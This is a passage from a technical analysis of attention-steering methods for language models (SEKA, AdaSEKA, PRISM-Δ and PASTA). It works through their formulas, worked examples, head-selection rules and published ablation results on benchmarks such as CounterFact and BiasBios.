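To mix the experts, AdaSEKA takes the query of the prompt's last token in each steered head. Li and colleagues chose the last token because it gathers information from the whole prompt and strongly affects what the model writes next. For expert *m*, with top directions *u* and singular values σ, the method computes

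$$a_m = \sum_{r=1}^{5} \sigma_{m,r}\,(q \cdot u_{m,r}), \qquad \alpha_m = \frac{a_m}{\max_{m'} |a_{m'}|}$$

The sum typically covers five directions. The edit then adds a weighted combination of the experts' projections to each marked key:

$$k' = k + g\sum_m \alpha_m P_m k$$

Suppose the raw values *a* are 3.0 for CounterFact, 1.2 for the synthetic expert, 0.9 for HotpotQA and −0.6 for BiasBios. Dividing each by 3.0 gives weights of 1, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. With a positive gain, the edit stretches the key along the directions of the first three and shrinks it along the BiasBios directions.

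The division always gives one expert a weight of 1 or −1. The weights would be the same if all four raw values were a hundred times smaller, so the mixing step cannot weaken the steering when none of the experts suits the prompt. The weights also stay fixed while the model generates its answer, although each new token has its own queries.

AdaSEKA's weights can also depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. SVD doesn't fix the sign of a direction, because reversing both *u* and its partner *v* gives the same matrix. This doesn't affect SEKA, since *u* and −*u* produce the same projection. But AdaSEKA uses *q* · *u*, which changes sign when *u* does. If two of the five terms are 2.0 and 1.5, their sum is 3.5, but reversing the second direction reduces it to 0.5. The sign of the alignment therefore has no fixed meaning unless the software applies a rule for orienting the directions, although Li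 and colleagues say the formula preserves it.

Stored directions keep their signs, so a given set of files behaves the same way each time. Tuning the overall gain can therefore correct a reversal that affects all the heads, but not reversals that differ from head to head. This may help explain another odd setting, on CounterFact with Gemma3-12B, where the tuned gain was +1.00 for SEKA but −5.0 for AdaSEKA. If the weights α were mostly negative in that model, a negative gain would still stretch the keys.

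AdaSEKA reduces the settings to tune from four to two, the gain and the threshold for choosing heads. The gain still differs by task. It was 3.0 on CounterFact for the other four models, but between 0.5 and 1.0 on BiasBios and Pronoun Change.

### Where the edit takes place

The key is a single vector in the formulas, but Qwen3 and Gemma 3 compute it in several steps. They multiply a token's vector by the key matrix, then normalise the result (rescale it to a standard size). They then apply rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries by an angle that depends on the token's position. Raschka describes normalisation as coming before the rotation and includes both families in a list of typical models.

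An edit before the normalisation would lose much of its effect. For example, stretching (2, 1) to (3, 1) increases its length from 2.24 to 3.16. Scaling it back to 2.24 gives (2.12, 0.71). An edit that should raise the score would then lower it, because the product with the query (1, 1) falls from 3 to 2.83.

The effect of editing a key after the rotation would depend on the token's position. For example, a quarter turn changes the key (2, 1) to (−1, 2), so stretching it along (1, 0) would act on the −1 instead of the 2. The answers in the synthetic prompts come within the first few dozen tokens, while a marked passage in a long prompt can be thousands of tokens further on, so directions learned from rotated keys might not suit keys rotated by very different angles. The added question also moves the sentence to later positions than in the neutral reading, so the recorded rotated keys would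 mix the effects of position and relevance.

Neither the paper nor the instructions published with the code specify which point SEKA uses. The paper's pseudocode orders the dimensions of the keys as prompt, token, head and entry. Common implementations of these models use that order until just before the rotation, then swap the token and head dimensions. This suggests that SEKA edits keys before position encoding, but the edit could come either before or after the normalisation.

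## Separating relevant from irrelevant context

SEKA decomposes the matrices for relevant and irrelevant questions separately. Ge and colleagues argue that this can pick directions that all keys share regardless of the question, so PRISM-Δ subtracts the irrelevant matrix from the relevant one before extracting directions.

Two invented matrices show the problem:

$$\Omega^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega^- = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega^+ - \Omega^- = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

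The first axis is by far the strongest, with a singular value of 10 in both matrices. A method that keeps only the strongest direction of Ω⁺ would choose this axis, even though its equal strength in both matrices means it can't be used to tell whether the question was relevant. Subtracting one matrix from the other removes the first axis and leaves only the second.

SEKA's negative projection keeps the weak directions of Ω⁻, so it could also select the second axis here. But it would select the same axis even if Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ were identical.

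The average key is probably a large part of what the readings share, and PRISM-Δ doesn't subtract it first either.

### Decomposing the difference

PRISM-Δ uses the same kind of contrastive triplets as SEKA. Both cross-covariance matrices have the neutral keys on the left, so their difference simplifies to

$$\Omega_\Delta = \Omega^+ - \Omega^- = \frac{H^\top (H^+ - H^-)}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\, d_i^\top$$

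Here *N* is the number of answer tokens, *h* is a token's neutral key, and *d* is its shift (its key after the relevant question minus its key after the irrelevant one). A token whose key is the same after both questions has zero shift and contributes nothing.

SVD then gives $\Omega_\Delta = U\Sigma V^\top$. PRISM-Δ keeps the strongest columns of *U* until their squared singular values make up at least a share γ of the total, as in SEA. The kept columns form the projection $P = U_k U_k^\top$, and the edit to a marked key is

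$$k' = k + g\,w\,Pk$$

The gain *g* applies to the whole model, and the head weight *w* adjusts it for each KV head. Each KV head has one projection instead of SEKA's two. Building the projections takes 3 to 8 minutes per model on one GPU, according to *PRISM-Delta* (2026), the model card that Ge and colleagues published with their stored projections. The card describes the subtraction as cancelling the shared structure and leaving "only what discriminates".

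### What Proposition 1 proves

Ge and colleagues support the subtraction with a two-part proposition about the energy of Ω_Δ along a unit vector *u*, which is the squared length of $u^\top\Omega_\Delta$. This product averages the tokens' shifts, weighting each by its neutral key's component along *u*. The energy is high if that component is accompanied by a consistent shift.

The first part states that, among all sets of *k* perpendicular directions, the top *k* columns of *U* capture the most energy. To prove it, substitute the SVD into the definition:

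$$\lVert u^\top \Omega_\Delta \rVert^2 = \sum_r \sigma_r^2\,(u \cdot u_r)^2$$

The energy along *u* is therefore a weighted sum of the squared singular values, with weights that add up to 1. For *k* perpendicular directions together, the weights add up to *k*. Each squared singular value has a total weight of at most 1, because projecting a vector onto a subspace never makes it longer. The total energy is largest when the *k* largest squared values each have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, and the top *k* columns of *U* achieve this.

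The second part is that the projection removes any direction along which the two matrices are the same. If $u^\top\Omega^+ = u^\top\Omega^-$, then $u^\top\Omega_\Delta = 0$ and the energy along *u* is zero. Every term in the sum above is zero or positive, so *u* must be perpendicular to every column of *U* with a non-zero singular value. A projection built from those columns gives *Pu* = 0, so the edit does not stretch the key along *u*. In the two-entry example, the first axis is such a direction.

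These are general facts about matrices. The first part would hold even for a matrix of random numbers, and neither part involves queries, attention weights or answers. So the proposition doesn't show that stretching keys along the chosen directions improves the model's output, or that the shared directions are useless, since stretching one of them could still draw attention to a marked token.

The projection also doesn't depend on which reading was the relevant one. Swapping the two matrices in the example changes the difference to −1.5 on the second axis. Singular values are never negative, so SVD again returns the second axis with a strength of 1.5. In general, reversing the sign of Ω_Δ leaves *P* unchanged. PRISM-Δ would therefore learn the same projections if someone had swapped the relevant and irrelevant labels on every question. The head weights would also be the same, because they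 depend only on the distance between the two keys.

The sign of the gain has to determine which way the edit pushes. *PRISM-Delta* notes that the edit rescales the projected component, and that validation data determine whether a positive or a negative gain helps. SEKA's positive projection, by contrast, depends on the labels, because SEKA builds it from the relevant reading alone.

### If every key shifted by the same amount

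A simple test of what the method extracts is to suppose that relevance moves every key by the same vector Δ. The shift *d* then equals Δ for every token and comes out of the sum:

$$\Omega_\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\,\Delta^\top = \bar h\,\Delta^\top$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean neutral key. This matrix has rank one, and its left and right singular vectors are $\bar h$ and Δ, each scaled to unit length. PRISM-Δ keeps only the left vector, so it would stretch marked keys along the mean key and discard the direction in which relevance had moved them.

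Suppose the neutral keys are (4, 1) and (2, −1), and the relevant question moves both by Δ = (0, 1) compared with the irrelevant one. The mean key is (3, 0), and

$$\Omega_\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares three possible edits, each with a strength of 0.5.

| Neutral key | Add Δ | Stretch along the mean key | Stretch along Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (4, 1.5) | (6, 1) | (4, 1.5) |
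| (2, −1) | (2, −0.5) | (3, −1) | (2, −1.5) |

Adding Δ is the only edit here that moves both keys in the direction the relevant question did. PRISM-Δ stretches the keys along the mean key, which doesn't change their second entry. Stretching them along Δ instead would move the second key the wrong way, because its component along Δ is negative and stretching would make it more negative.

This matrix also shows why it matters which side *u* is on in the proposition. The proof in the paper's first version states the condition as $\Omega^+u = \Omega^-u$, with *u* on the right. The direction (1, 0) meets that condition here because $\Omega_\Delta u$ is zero, yet it is the direction PRISM-Δ keeps. The guarantee holds for left singular vectors only if *u* multiplies the matrices from the left.

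Many activation-steering methods add a difference vector directly. *Activation Addition*, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, runs two contrasting prompts, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, and adds the result at one token position while the model generates text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a variant for single concepts. For each noun in a list, it subtracts the average activation over all the nouns from that noun's activation, rescales the result to length 1 for most models, and adds a multiple of it. Both methods keep the sign of the difference and would recover Δ in the constant-shift case.

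In prompt highlighting, adding *g*Δ to every marked key changes all their scores for a given query by the same amount, $g(q\cdot\Delta)/\sqrt d$. The edit would therefore act like a fixed bias and could not favour the useful words within a long span.

Subtracting the average neutral key first would not help PRISM-Δ in this case. The left side of the product would average to zero, so Ω_Δ would be zero and the method would find no direction. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) leaves its matrix uncentred for a related reason, since centring would discard the mean key difference, which is a strong direction. But that method, which aims to stop steering vectors from disturbing attention, puts key differences on both sides of the product. A constant difference Δ therefore gives ΔΔᵀ, whose top direction is Δ. Its differences are between tokens that receive a lot of attention and tokens that receive little,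 but the same construction would work for relevant and irrelevant readings.

Real shifts vary from token to token, which splits the matrix into two parts:

$$\Omega_\Delta = \bar h\,\bar d^\top + C$$

The first part is the mean key times the mean shift. The second, *C*, is the covariance between neutral keys and shifts, which reflects how the shift depends on the token. PRISM-Δ extracts something other than the mean key to the extent that *C* matters. The first part could dominate in the Qwen3-1.7B heads where Li and colleagues saw keys shift in broadly the same direction. They gave this consistency as a reason to steer keys at all, but left singular vectors are worst at recovering a highly consistent shift.

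### Signal or noise

To check whether the subtraction removes shared directions, Ge and colleagues took the top left singular vector from each of the 288 KV heads in Qwen3-4B and computed the absolute cosine similarity for every pair. This similarity is 1 if two vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Average similarity | Separate (Ω⁺) | Differential (Ω_Δ) | Random vectors |
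|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.254 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| Early layers | 0.353 | 0.053 | 0.071 |

The random value matches the theoretical prediction for vectors with 128 entries, roughly $\sqrt{2/(128\pi)}$. The separate directions are more than three times as similar as random ones, so the heads share something in Ω⁺. The subtraction removes nearly all of this similarity.

The result also suggests that the constant shift is not the main pattern in this model. If it were, PRISM-Δ's top direction would be the mean key. If the mean key also dominates Ω⁺, both sets of directions would then be about equally similar across heads, but the two similarities differ greatly.

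The contents of the differential directions are less clear. The first version of the paper concluded that each head extracts a nearly independent discriminative direction. The revised version says only that the pattern is consistent with removing shared directions, and that cosine similarity does not identify their content. This caution is justified because pure noise would also give a cosine similarity near 0.071.

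Comparing directions across heads is a weak test. Each head has its own key matrix, so the fifth entry of a key in one head need not correspond to the fifth entry in another. Rotating all of a head's keys and queries together leaves every dot product unchanged, although position encoding limits which rotations a model can use. Two heads could therefore represent relevance in the same way and still have directions that look unrelated. We should expect low similarity whether each head has its own signal, all heads share a signal in different coordinates, or the directions are noise.

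A better test would split the triplets into two halves, compute the top direction for each head from each half, and compare the two directions within the same head. A real signal should give a similarity close to 1, while noise should give about 0.071.

### How selective the projection is

The similarity figures describe only the strongest direction in each head, but PRISM-Δ keeps many more. For the three Qwen3 models on BiasBios, Ge and colleagues set the energy threshold to 0.998. In the first version of their paper, they report that this kept between 70 and 110 of the 128 directions in each of Qwen3-4B's steered heads, with a median of 96. For the two Gemma models, whose keys have 256 entries, the median was 182 or 183.

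A projection that keeps three quarters of the directions mostly enlarges the whole key. If a key has equal strength in all 128 directions and the projection keeps 96 of them, 75% of the key's squared length lies inside the projection. The tuned gain was 0.40 and a typical head weight is about 0.7, so the edit multiplies the part inside the projection by 1.28. The key becomes 22% longer but turns by only about 6 degrees. Real keys are not spread out so evenly, so the figures for a particular head could be quite different.

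How the directions are ranked also matters less than the proposition suggests, because all kept directions get the same gain. The strongest has no more influence on the projection than the 96th. The subtraction affects the edit only by determining which quarter of the directions to leave out.

A threshold this high can keep even a direction that is almost entirely shared. Suppose the first axis in the opening example had a singular value of 10 after relevant questions and 9.9 after irrelevant ones. The difference would be 0.1 on the first axis and 1.5 on the second. The second axis would hold 99.6% of the squared total, just below the 99.8% threshold, so PRISM-Δ would keep both axes and stretch the entire key. Differences this small are likely even along directions that relevance does not affect, because the estimates come from only a few hundred answer tokens.

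Ge and colleagues found that varying the threshold between 0.990 and 0.998 changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy on BiasBios by less than 0.1 points. This makes the threshold easy to choose, but it also means the weakest directions in that range hardly matter. The thresholds for Pronoun Change were lower, between 0.70 and 0.90, so its projections may be more selective.

The scores Li and colleagues report for random projections in SEKA's selected heads show how much a method can gain without learning any directions.

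| Model and test | Unsteered | Random projections | Learned projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact efficacy | 45.00% | 94.96% | 99.02% |
| Qwen3-4B, BiasBios accuracy | 79.84% | 86.62% | 91.02% |
| Gemma3-12B, CounterFact efficacy | 45.34% | 63.08% | 98.86% |

In Qwen3-4B, random projections achieved more than 90% of the gain on CounterFact and about 60% of it on BiasBios. Learned directions mattered far more in Gemma3-12B. A useful control for PRISM-Δ would stretch the whole marked key by the same factor, which would show how much the choice of directions adds.

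### The ablation

Ge and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on BiasBios with and without the subtraction, and with and without the head weights. Without the weights, every steered head gets the same gain.

| BiasBios accuracy | With head weights | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Differential directions | 92.38% | 91.42% |
| Separate directions | 91.52% | 91.44% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from combining differential directions with head weights. Differential directions add 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 biographies, when used with head weights, but lower the score by one biography when used with equal weights. Similarly, head weights add 0.96 points with differential directions and only 0.08 with separate ones.

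Ge and colleagues attribute this to the number of heads steered. The subtraction is paired with a lower threshold for steering a head, which brings in more weak and noisy heads, and the weights then reduce those heads' effect. This is plausible, but it makes the ablation poor evidence that the differential directions are themselves better. If the directions isolated relevance more cleanly, we might expect them to help at least a little with equal weights too.

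On CounterFact, Qwen3-4B scored 99.14% with the full method, 98.84% with separate directions and 98.62% with equal weights. The subtraction adds 0.30 points, or 15 of 5,000 items. The comparison has no version that lacks both components, so these results can't show whether the two again depend on each other.

SEKA scores 99.02% on the same test, higher than both reduced versions of PRISM-Δ, although it also uses separate directions and weights its steered heads equally. SEKA has its own tuned gain and threshold, so part of the 0.30-point difference may come from settings that suit the full PRISM-Δ better than its reduced versions.

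### Rescued and lost biographies

Ge and colleagues also compared PRISM-Δ with SEKA biography by biography. With Qwen3-4B, SEKA got 454 of the 5,000 wrong. PRISM-Δ got 154 of these right but got 81 wrong that SEKA had right, a net gain of 73 biographies, or 1.46 percentage points. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

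The subtraction accounts for only part of this gain, because the methods also differ in their head weights and settings. Even without either component, PRISM-Δ scored 0.52 points higher than SEKA.

One rescued biography begins with "assistant professor of psychology at NUS". SEKA answered "psychologist", while PRISM-Δ gave the correct label, "professor". In another, SEKA labelled a "Performance Architect at Cisco" a software engineer, and PRISM-Δ answered "architect". The first version of the paper said that words like "psychology" and "Cisco" pull SEKA towards a related occupation, and that the subtraction suppresses these shared features. The revised version says that the examples fit this explanation but do not identify the cause.

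A similar case from Li and colleagues suggests that the error often comes from the model itself. Given their biography of Michelle, an adjunct assistant professor in a psychiatry department, the unsteered Qwen3-4B also answered "psychologist". SEKA made "professor" nearly nine times as likely, but not likely enough to change the answer. In cases like this one, SEKA pushes in the right direction but not enough, and a stronger or better distributed push might correct the answer without changing the direction.

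Other rescued cases don't fit the explanation as well. SEKA labelled "a Maine comedian" a photographer, although the quoted text contains no word related to photography. The scoring also favours answers that repeat the job title as written, but a psychology professor may well be a psychologist, and a performance architect at Cisco probably does work closer to software engineering than to designing buildings.

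The 81 lost biographies tend to describe the person's occupation briefly or ambiguously. Ge and colleagues suggested in the first version that the differential signal is weak in such texts.

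## Choosing and weighting the heads

SEKA and PRISM-Δ can compute a projection for every KV head, but in many heads the keys barely change with the question, and stretching those keys may disturb whatever else the heads do. A highlighting method therefore needs a rule for which heads to steer and how strongly. PASTA chooses its heads by trial, SEKA uses a cut-off, and PRISM-Δ gives each head a weight.

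### Which heads respond to relevance

Li and colleagues measure a head's response by how far its keys move when an irrelevant question replaces a relevant one:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert k_i^+ - k_i^- \rVert$$

The sum runs over the answer tokens in the contrastive triplets. Suppose one token's key moves from (2, 0) to (2, 0.3) and another's from (1, 1) to (1, 0.9). The distances are 0.3 and 0.1, so D is 0.2. The two keys moved in opposite directions, but D measures only distance. A head whose keys move in random directions can therefore score as high as one whose keys move in a consistent direction.

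In all four sizes of Qwen3 that Li and colleagues mapped, the larger distances were in the middle and late layers, and keys in the early layers hardly moved. The architecture partly explains this. In the first layer, a token's key depends only on the token itself, because no attention step has yet added information from the question. D must therefore be zero there if the software reads the keys before position encoding.

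D varies moderately between layers. In Qwen3-4B, Ge and colleagues report an average D of 0.137 over all heads and 0.175 in the middle third of the layers, which implies an average of about 0.118 in the other layers. The averages for the two Gemma models are much higher, at 0.451 and 0.509. But D is in the same units as the keys and tends to be larger in models with larger keys, so these higher averages don't mean that Gemma responds more strongly to relevance.

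Li and colleagues connect the pattern to retrieval heads, which copy information from the prompt into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is also the token the model writes next. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9.

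About 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. Switching off the 50 strongest heads brought every tested model below 50 on the hidden-sentence test, while switching off random heads did much less harm. When the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, a model without its retrieval heads fluently recommended going to the beach instead. Fine-tuned models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models.

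Retrieval is concentrated in fewer heads in some models than in others. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, switched off 40 retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 79 in Qwen3-8B. They used a lower cut-off for Qwen3-8B because its retrieval is spread over more heads.

According to Li and colleagues, retrieval heads lie almost exclusively in the middle and late layers, where D is also large. But this agreement is only by layer. The retrieval score depends on what a query head attends to while the model writes, whereas D depends on how a KV head's keys change in response to a question. SEKA can also steer far more heads than are needed for retrieval. In their speed test on Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues steered 175 of the 288 KV heads. The 79 retrieval heads can belong to at most 79 KV heads, so at least 96 of the steered KV heads contained no retrieval heads.

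### Testing heads one at a time

To choose which heads to steer in PASTA, Zhang and colleagues steer one head at a time, score the model on 1,000 training examples from a task, and rank the heads by score. They do this for four tasks (BiasBios, CounterFact, Pronoun Change and the JSON test) and steer only the heads that rank in the top *k* for every task.

Even if the four rankings were unrelated, some heads would make all four lists by chance. The table compares the published counts with the number expected by chance, calculated from the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B and the 448 in GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model.

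| Model | Top *k* per task | Heads on all four lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 300 | 25 | 8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 400 | 53 | 24 |
| LLaMA-7B | 500 | 86 | 58 |
| GPT-J | 250 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-J | 300 | 111 | 90 |
| GPT-J | 350 | 153 | 167 |

The best heads to steer overlap somewhat across tasks in LLaMA-7B, but hardly at all in GPT-J. Consistent with this, replacing heads chosen for each task with the shared set lowered the average benchmark score by about one point for LLaMA-7B and eight for GPT-J. Most of GPT-J's drop came from the JSON test, where the share of answers naming the right occupation fell from 79.4% to 18.6%.

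The heads chosen by the search also work less well on a task that was left out of it. LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3% unsteered and 95.5% with PASTA, but PASTA's average fell to 85.9% when the search excluded the task being tested. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. Steering more heads makes the model follow the highlighted instruction more closely, but past some point the content of its answers gets worse.

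When Li and colleagues ran the search on newer models, it took about two hours, compared with one to two minutes for SEKA's selection. They also ran PASTA with heads derived from SEKA's rule. Because SEKA selects KV heads and PASTA steers query heads, they carried the selection over in two ways, producing the sets labeled "KV-head" and "transformed" in the table.

| Model and test | Unsteered | KV-head set | Transformed set | PASTA's search |
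|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact efficacy | 45.00 | 83.62 | 82.60 | 97.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, BiasBios accuracy | 79.84 | 89.58 | 79.34 | 87.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, P. Score | 93.14 | 55.40 | 95.82 | 47.20 |
| Gemma3-4B, P. Score | 41.34 | 67.39 | 21.89 | 16.09 |
| Gemma3-12B, BiasBios accuracy | 91.26 | 94.72 | 94.72 | 76.24 |

For Qwen3-4B, a different set of heads scores best on each of the three tests. The set from the two-hour search is clearly best on CounterFact but halves the P. Score. One possible reason is that testing heads one at a time misses their combined effect, and heads that are harmless individually may do a lot of harm together.

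Li and colleagues compare SEKA with the best of PASTA's three results for each score. This favors PASTA, because no single set of heads would reach all of those scores. It also means that PASTA's results reflect the choice of heads as much as the way it edits attention.

Other methods rank heads without steering them. Rong and colleagues measure attention just before the model writes its first token and keep the heads that attend most to the relevant parts of the program. They chose that moment because generated text soon starts to take up attention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which steers attention in a fact-checking model, switches off each head in turn on 300 examples, measures how much the model's uncertainty changes, and keeps the 100 heads with the largest effect. This identifies heads that matter for the task, though such a head can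 still be a bad one to steer.

### SEKA's cut-off

SEKA steers only the heads whose D is at least a threshold δ, and it applies the same gain to each. Computing D requires no task data, but Li and colleagues still tune δ on each benchmark. Of the settings, δ and the positive gain affected the scores most.

The tuned thresholds vary a lot by task and model. For the Qwen3 models they were 0.10 to 0.15 on CounterFact and BiasBios and 0.20 to 0.23 on Pronoun Change, so SEKA steers fewer heads when the highlighted text is an instruction. For Gemma3-12B the threshold was 0.50 on CounterFact and zero on BiasBios. Since D is never negative, a threshold of zero steers every head.

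Small changes in the threshold δ can considerably change the number of heads selected. On the Lost-in-the-Middle test with Qwen3-8B, a threshold of 0.16 selected 58 KV heads and 0.18 selected 31. Thresholds of 0.165 and 0.17, which selected 48 and 41 heads, best evened out accuracy between the middle and the ends of the prompt.

Ge and colleagues mapped which heads the rule excludes, apparently in Qwen3-4B. SEKA left 108 heads unsteered, including 90% of those in the early layers. If "early" means the first 12 of the 36 layers, about 86 of the 108 were in those layers, and SEKA steered nearly 90% of the heads in the later layers. The rule's main effect in that setting was to skip the early layers.

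### Random directions in the chosen heads

Li and colleagues tested the random projections in all heads as well as in the chosen ones, to separate the effect of the heads from that of the directions. The pronoun rows report the All-changed P. Score.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Learned, chosen heads | Random, chosen heads | Random, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 45.00 | 99.02 | 94.96 | 86.12 |
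| Qwen3-14B, CounterFact | 37.56 | 98.92 | 86.28 | 95.26 |
| Gemma3-12B, CounterFact | 45.34 | 98.86 | 63.08 | 60.96 |
| Qwen3-4B, BiasBios | 79.84 | 91.02 | 86.62 | 71.76 |
| Gemma3-12B, BiasBios | 91.26 | 93.04 | 91.84 | 90.54 |
| Qwen3-4B, pronouns | 90.52 | 93.26 | 88.66 | 36.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, pronouns | 97.84 | 98.26 | 97.90 | 80.85 |
| Gemma3-12B, pronouns | 94.96 | 97.24 | 51.24 | 58.76 |

Random directions can help because a random projection that keeps, say, three quarters of the directions also keeps, on average, about three quarters of the dot product between query and key. Adding the projected key to the original key therefore mostly strengthens the head's existing attention to the marked words. On CounterFact, where the model only has to rank the marked fact above the old one, random projections gave Qwen3-4B three quarters of SEKA's gain even when applied to every head.

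For Qwen3-4B, the choice of heads matters more than the choice of directions. On CounterFact, restricting random projections to the chosen heads adds 8.84 points, and replacing them with learned directions adds another 4.06. On Pronoun Change, the same restriction raises the score by almost 52 points, nearly all of it by avoiding damage from the steering. Learned directions then turn a loss of about 2 points into a gain of nearly 3.

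In Gemma3-12B, by contrast, the directions matter more than the choice of heads. On CounterFact, choosing the heads adds about 2 points and learning the directions adds about 36. On Pronoun Change, applying random directions to all heads does slightly less harm than applying them only to the chosen ones. Learned directions beat random ones in the same heads for all five models on all five scores. Restricting random directions to the chosen heads helped in 18 of the 25 cases and hurt in the other seven, six of them in Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B.

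Some of these differences are probably noise. For Gemma3-12B on BiasBios, the tuned threshold is zero, so every head is chosen and the last two columns should match. They differ by 1.30 points, presumably because the random projections differ.

Li and colleagues conclude that learned directions and head selection are both essential. Their evidence for learned directions is strong, but they didn't try learned directions on all heads, so the experiment can't show that selection is still needed once the directions are good.

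PRISM-Δ comes close to that missing test. Its formula has no cut-off, so it steers every head. On Pronoun Change with Qwen3-4B, its published settings multiply the chosen part of a typical head's keys by about 1.10, and the All-changed P. Score rises to 94.60. SEKA's tuned gain for the same model and test gives a multiplier of 1.08, yet its ablation with random projections in all heads lowered the score to 36.95. Such a small multiplier is unlikely to cause so large a drop, and the ablation may have used a larger one. Either way, steering every head isn't harmful in itself.

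### Weights that hardly differ

PRISM-Δ replaces the cut-off with a smooth function called softplus:

$$w = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,D-\delta}\right)$$

Ge and colleagues chose softplus to give strong heads their full effect and weak heads almost none. To compare it with SEKA's rule, they varied δ from 0.06 to 0.20 on BiasBios with Qwen3-4B. SEKA did best at 0.12 and lost 3.14 points when δ fell to 0.06, while PRISM-Δ varied by only 0.60 points over that range. They attribute the difference to softplus, which reduces the effect of noisy heads that SEKA steers at full strength.

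The published settings don't support this explanation. The table applies the formula with δ = 0.08 and a gain of 0.40, the values Ge and colleagues used for this model and test. The last column is the factor by which PRISM-Δ stretches the chosen part of a key.

| Head | D | SEKA's weight (δ = 0.12) | PRISM-Δ's weight | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response to relevance | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.26 |
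| At SEKA's cut-off | 0.12 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Average head | 0.137 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| Average head in the middle layers | 0.175 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Very strong response | 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.37 |

A head that doesn't respond to relevance at all still gets 90% of the average head's weight. The first-layer heads are an example, because their keys are the same after both questions and so contain no difference from which to learn a projection. The weights are nearly uniform among heads with ordinary values of D.

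The weights stay well above zero because D can't be negative and the thresholds are small. Softplus equals ln 2, or 0.69, when D equals δ, and near that point it rises by only half as much as D does. A weight as low as 0.05 would require D to be about 3 below δ. Across all 15 combinations of model and test, the largest δ for PRISM-Δ is 0.50, so the weight can't fall below 0.47.

Accuracy barely changes with δ because changing δ acts almost like a small change in gain. Raising δ from 0.06 to 0.20 lowers the average head's weight from 0.73 to 0.66 and shifts the other heads' weights by similar amounts. This has almost the same effect as keeping δ at 0.08 and lowering the gain from 0.41 to 0.37. Ge and colleagues found separately that accuracy changes by less than half a point for gains between 0.38 and 0.50. The sweep therefore shows that PRISM-Δ still works with slightly weaker steering, but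 it provides little evidence about how the method handles noisy heads.

In SEKA, by contrast, lowering δ adds new heads at full strength, so total steering increases unless the gain is reduced. SEKA also stretches keys harder on this test, by a factor of about 1.5 along its positive directions. Some of the 3.14-point loss may therefore come from too much steering. The heads SEKA leaves out can't be very harmful in themselves, because PRISM-Δ steers them at nearly the same strength as the others and scores higher than SEKA does at its best threshold.

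A steeper softplus could separate the heads. Multiplying D − δ by 50 inside the function and dividing the result by 50 would give a weight of 0.0004 to a head with no response, 0.06 to the average head and 0.42 to a very strong one. Testing this version with the gain raised to match would show whether weighting heads by D helps.

### The test with equal weights

The best evidence for weighting the heads differently is Ge and colleagues' ablation on Qwen3-4B, where setting all the weights to 1 lowered the score by 0.96 points on BiasBios and 0.52 on CounterFact.

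But setting the weights to 1 also raises nearly all of them. With the gain still at 0.40, this makes steering about 38% stronger in the average head. To steer as strongly with the original weights, PRISM-Δ would need a gain of about 0.55, and accuracy declines above 0.50. On CounterFact, steering becomes about 44% stronger. Ge and colleagues list one tuned gain for each model and test, and don't mention a separate one for the equal-weight runs.

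The lower scores could therefore come from steering too hard, from losing the differences between heads, or from both. Excess strength may not fully explain the drop, since the same change barely lowered scores with separate directions. An equal-weight run with a gain of 0.29 would separate the two effects by keeping the average strength the same. It would probably score very close to the full method, given how similar the weights are.

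## Steering values as well as keys

Editing a marked token's key changes how much attention a head gives the token, but not the token's value. The head's output is still a weighted average of values. In the Garnett example, "baseball" has the value (0, 1), so stretching its key can bring the output closer to (0, 1) but never past it. If a marked token's value holds little of the information needed to answer, extra attention won't add it.

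PRISM-ΔV, the second variant from Ge and colleagues, edits the values of marked tokens along with their keys.

### Three added terms

Suppose an edit changes the attention weights by Δα and the values by Δ*v*. Multiplying out the head's output gives

$$o'_i = \sum_j (\alpha_{ij} + \Delta\alpha_{ij})(v_j + \Delta v_j) = o_i + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij}\,v_j}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in H} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta v_j}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in H} \Delta\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta v_j}_{\text{product}}$$

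The attention term covers every token, because a marked token can gain weight only if others lose it. The content and product terms cover only the marked set *H*, because only those tokens' values change. Key-only methods produce only the attention term, and the other two are zero.

The value edit has the same form as the key edit:

$$v'_j = v_j + g_V\,w_V\,P_V v_j$$

PRISM-ΔV computes the projection and head weight for values the same way it does for keys, but uses the values recorded at the answer tokens. The value gain is a separate setting.

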